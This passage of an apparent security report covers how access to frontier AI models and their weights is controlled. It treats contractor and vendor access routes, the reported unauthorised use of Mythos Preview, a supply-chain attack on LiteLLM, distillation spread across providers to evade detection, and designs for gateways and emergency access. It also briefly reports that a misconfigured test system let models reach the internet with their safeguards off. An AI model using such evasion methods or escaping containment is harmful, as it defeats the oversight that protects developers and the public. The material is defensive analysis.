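| Path | Why it exists | What the developer's own gate may miss |
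|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | Customers want the model on a cloud service they already use | Login checks and records, which the partner handles |
| Reseller | Customers want one account for many companies' models | Who the end user is |
| Contractor's environment | Outside staff help to build and test models | Who is really using the contractor's permissions |
| Test system | Evaluators need models without the usual safeguards | Anything the test system's own controls let through |
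| Internal tool | Employees run experiments and unreleased models | Everything, if the tool connects straight to the inference servers |

Tightening controls on one access route can push users to another. According to ASIS International, a US House committee report found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls. Test systems can also fail to contain the models inside them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfigured outside test environment let Claude models reach the internet while their cyber safeguards were off.

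Internal tools may be the most serious gap because they can give access to more dangerous models than the public gate does. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of model that companies run internally, including some with no safeguards, some deliberately trained to misbehave for research, and some fine-tuned to show how dangerous a model could become. A company may never evaluate some of these models because it doesn't plan to release them. The essay recommends that companies inventory their internal models and protect the riskier ones better than the public model. Without an inventory, a company can't be sure that all its models are behind the gate.

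### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A handful of unauthorised people in a private online chat were using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for a contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group guessed where the model was by combining this access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI models.

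The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report later that month, but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group stuck to simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, so most of the details depend on Bloomberg's unnamed source.

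Public accounts don't establish whether the group's requests also went through Anthropic's main gateway. If they did, they would probably have looked like a contractor's ordinary work, and a check for harmful prompts would have found nothing wrong with a request for a website. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The leak came through a contractor, so his estimate left out some of the people who could cause one.

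An intrusion in October 2026 also came through suppliers. Cathedral, a security startup, was testing Anthropic's defences under the company's programme for reporting flaws. It spent several days on Anthropic's own software before moving on to outside business tools, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Its AI agents then reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that the agents did not reach the source code or the weights. It also said that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had cut off access the same day. Separate barriers around the weights may have limited the damage, but the agents might have got further with more time.

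### When attackers compromise the gate

LiteLLM is gateway software that companies run themselves to reach many providers' models through one point. It needs a key for each provider, so an attacker who breaks into it may get all the keys. A model developer's own gateway is a different system, but it also concentrates credentials and traffic in one place.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. The system that built LiteLLM's releases did not restrict Trivy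 to a known version, and it ran every step in one shared environment that also held long-lived passwords for publishing. The compromised scanner could therefore read those passwords, which the attackers used to publish the malicious versions.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The LiteLLM team says they were available for about 40 minutes. The download count fits PyPI's figure better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. The number of victims is unknown, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

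Companies that used LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because it fixed the versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes.

Tom's Hardware reports that a criminal group used the LiteLLM compromise to break into Mercor, and that data stolen from Mercor later helped outsiders find Mythos Preview. If the reports are right, an attack on one company's gateway software contributed within weeks to the unauthorised use of another company's restricted model.

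LiteLLM had a second serious problem that spring. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a flaw in the code that checks API keys. The flaw let someone without a valid key read and possibly change the gateway's database, which could expose the credentials stored there. According to NIST's vulnerability database, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it.

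A central gateway makes some repairs easier. LiteLLM's staff could check the last 20 releases, replace the publishing credentials and issue one clean version for everyone. But one bad release could also expose the keys to many services at once. Dholakia and Jaff's main remedy was a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. They also planned to use short-lived credentials for publishing. Both changes were meant to stop a compromised scanner from publishing a release.

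### What one company's log misses

Even the strongest gate records only the requests that reach its owner. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies spread their distillation campaigns over several providers "to avoid single-point detection". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the operators removed identifying information before central software sent each request to a service with available quota.

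Suppose three providers each investigate any group of accounts that sends more than 10,000 suspicious requests a day. A campaign that sends 8,000 to each provider will not trigger an investigation, even though it collects 24,000 answers a day.

A provider's own log may also have intentional gaps. Some business customers want zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can catch an attack as it happens, but if investigators learn about a new technique months later, they have no old prompts to search.

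Providers can fill some of the gaps by sharing indicators, which are signs that link activity to an attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members can also share information on suspected attackers and their methods. A network address or payment card is a precise indicator, but an attacker can replace it quickly. Behaviour is harder to disguise. Help Net Security lists round-the-clock use with no idle periods as one indicator, but an honest customer whose AI agents work overnight would show the same pattern.

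The benefit depends on what companies do with a shared warning. In an invented example, three companies serve the same million honest customers. Each company wrongly flags 0.1% of them and has a 50% chance of detecting a given campaign, independently of the others.

| Rule for blocking a customer | Honest customers blocked | Chance of detecting the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Each company uses only its own flags | 1,000 at each company | 50% at each company |
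| All three block anyone whom one of them flags | About 3,000 at every company | 87.5% |
| All three block anyone whom at least two of them flag | About 3 at every company | 50% |

The second rule catches more campaigns but triples the number of honest customers each company blocks, and those customers lose all three services at once. The third rule looks almost free of errors only because we assume the companies make mistakes independently. A researcher whose work resembles distillation would probably look suspicious to all three companies.

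Sharing also reveals who a company's customers are and how it detects attacks, and a leak from any member could tell attackers what to change. Companies should therefore share specific indicators with an expiry date instead of whole logs. A company that receives a warning should examine its own evidence rather than ban a customer on a competitor's word.

### Three designs for one deployment

Anderson's requirement that nobody can bypass the reference monitor does not mean that one machine has to do all the checking. Several gates can meet it if every path has one. Consider an invented company that gives 10 million answers a day to 2,000 business customers. It also has 40 engineers who work with the weights and five investigators who search the logs. It could choose one of three designs:

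- **Single gate:** one system and one team control answers, weights and logs.
- **Separate gates, one policy:** each asset has its own gate with its own machines and keys, and a central system sets the rules for all three.
- **Independent gates:** three teams choose their own software, write their own rules and manage their own accounts.

| What goes wrong | Single gate | Separate gates, one policy | Independent gates |
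|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the gate that serves customers | Answers, weights and logs are at risk | Mainly answers are at risk | Mainly answers are at risk |
| Attackers find a flaw in the gateway software | Everything is at risk | Everything is at risk if the gates share the software | One gate is at risk if the teams use different software |
| Someone corrupts the central rules | Everything is at risk | Everything is at risk | There are no central rules |
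| An administrator is corrupt | The administrator can steal data and erase the evidence | Damage stays at one gate, unless the administrator also controls the policy system | Damage stays at one gate |
| An employee leaves | One cancellation ends all access | One cancellation ends all access | Three teams must each cancel access |
| Staff forget about a test server with a copy of the weights | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained |

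The gate that serves customers has to accept connections from the whole internet, so it is the most exposed part of the company. In a single-gate design, a flaw in that gate could give an attacker access to the weights. In the other two designs, the gate for the weights can refuse all connections from outside the company.

Independent gates limit the damage from the most kinds of attack but create more opportunities for ordinary mistakes. If each team independently forgets to cancel 2% of departing staff's accounts, about 6% of those who had accounts at all three gates will keep access to at least one. Investigators also have to match account names and times across three logs before they can see what one person did.

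Separate gates under one policy would suit this company best, with two changes. The gate for the weights should enforce its egress cap and two-person approval locally, so that the central system can tighten these limits but not loosen them. A different team should run the log store, as recommended earlier. The company would still have to find and close the forgotten test server by other means.

A company with only one security engineer may be safer with a single gate than with three that nobody maintains properly. It could still keep the weights on a separate network and send a copy of the log to an outside store, which would limit the damage from the two worst failures at fairly low cost.

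### Failing open and failing closed

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when one of its checks stops working. A gate that fails open lets requests through without the check, and one that fails closed refuses them until the check works again.

Suppose the invented company's abuse classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the gate fails open, it will release about 3.65 million unchecked answers a year. A hostile client can also overload the classifier and then send the requests it would have blocked. If the gate fails closed, the same attack shuts out every customer.

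Failing closed causes more downtime when a request depends on many parts. If the gate needs five parts that fail independently, and each works 99.9% of the time, the service will be down for about 44 hours a year.

The company can reduce this disruption by choosing a separate response for each part. The gate for the weights can close in nearly every case, because 40 engineers can wait more easily than 2,000 customers.

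| Part that fails | Response at the gate for answers | Response at the gate for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Accept existing short-lived tokens until they expire | Close |
| Usage counter | Apply a low fixed limit on each machine | Close |
| Abuse classifier | Offer only a less capable model | Not applicable |
| Central policy system | Keep the last approved rules and grant nothing new | Keep existing sessions for a few minutes, then close |
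| Log store | Save entries locally for a limited time | Close |

A gate that keeps using the last approved rules while the policy system is down won't receive cancellations. A thief could keep using a key the company has just cancelled until the system recovers, so the gate should close if the failure lasts too long.

People who respond to an attack face the same choice. PyPI at first blocked every version of LiteLLM, as Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) observed on the day of the attack in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. This stopped the malicious versions from spreading but also kept developers from installing safe ones. After Cathedral's intrusion, Anthropic switched off the vulnerable business software until its makers confirmed they had fixed it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*. Both organisations accepted a temporary loss of service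 because they couldn't yet tell which parts were safe.

### Emergency access

A gate that fails closed can lock out the people who need to repair it. If engineers reach the gate through the same login service as everyone else, they can't get in when that service is down. The "break glass" credentials that companies keep for such emergencies can be more powerful than any ordinary account and can skip the usual checks.

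An attacker may steal such a credential, or cause an outage so that staff use it and then take over their session. The company should assume that an attacker might be behind any outage and design emergency access accordingly:

1. Two people hold separate hardware keys, and the gate opens only if both use them.
2. The session expires after an hour and allows only repairs, such as restarting a service or restoring its last approved version. It gives no access to the weights and no power to delete log entries.
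3. Each use alerts a team that doesn't run the gate and creates a record in a store that works when the main log is down.
4. The company replaces the credentials after each use, and someone who was not involved reviews what happened.

Staff should practise the procedure. If they discover during a real outage that one of the keys doesn't work, they may be tempted to switch off the gate's checks altogether.

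Closing the gate should be easier than reopening it. The company can let any one of several on-duty engineers close it immediately but require two people to reopen it. A corrupt engineer acting alone could then cause an outage but could not use the emergency system to get at the weights.
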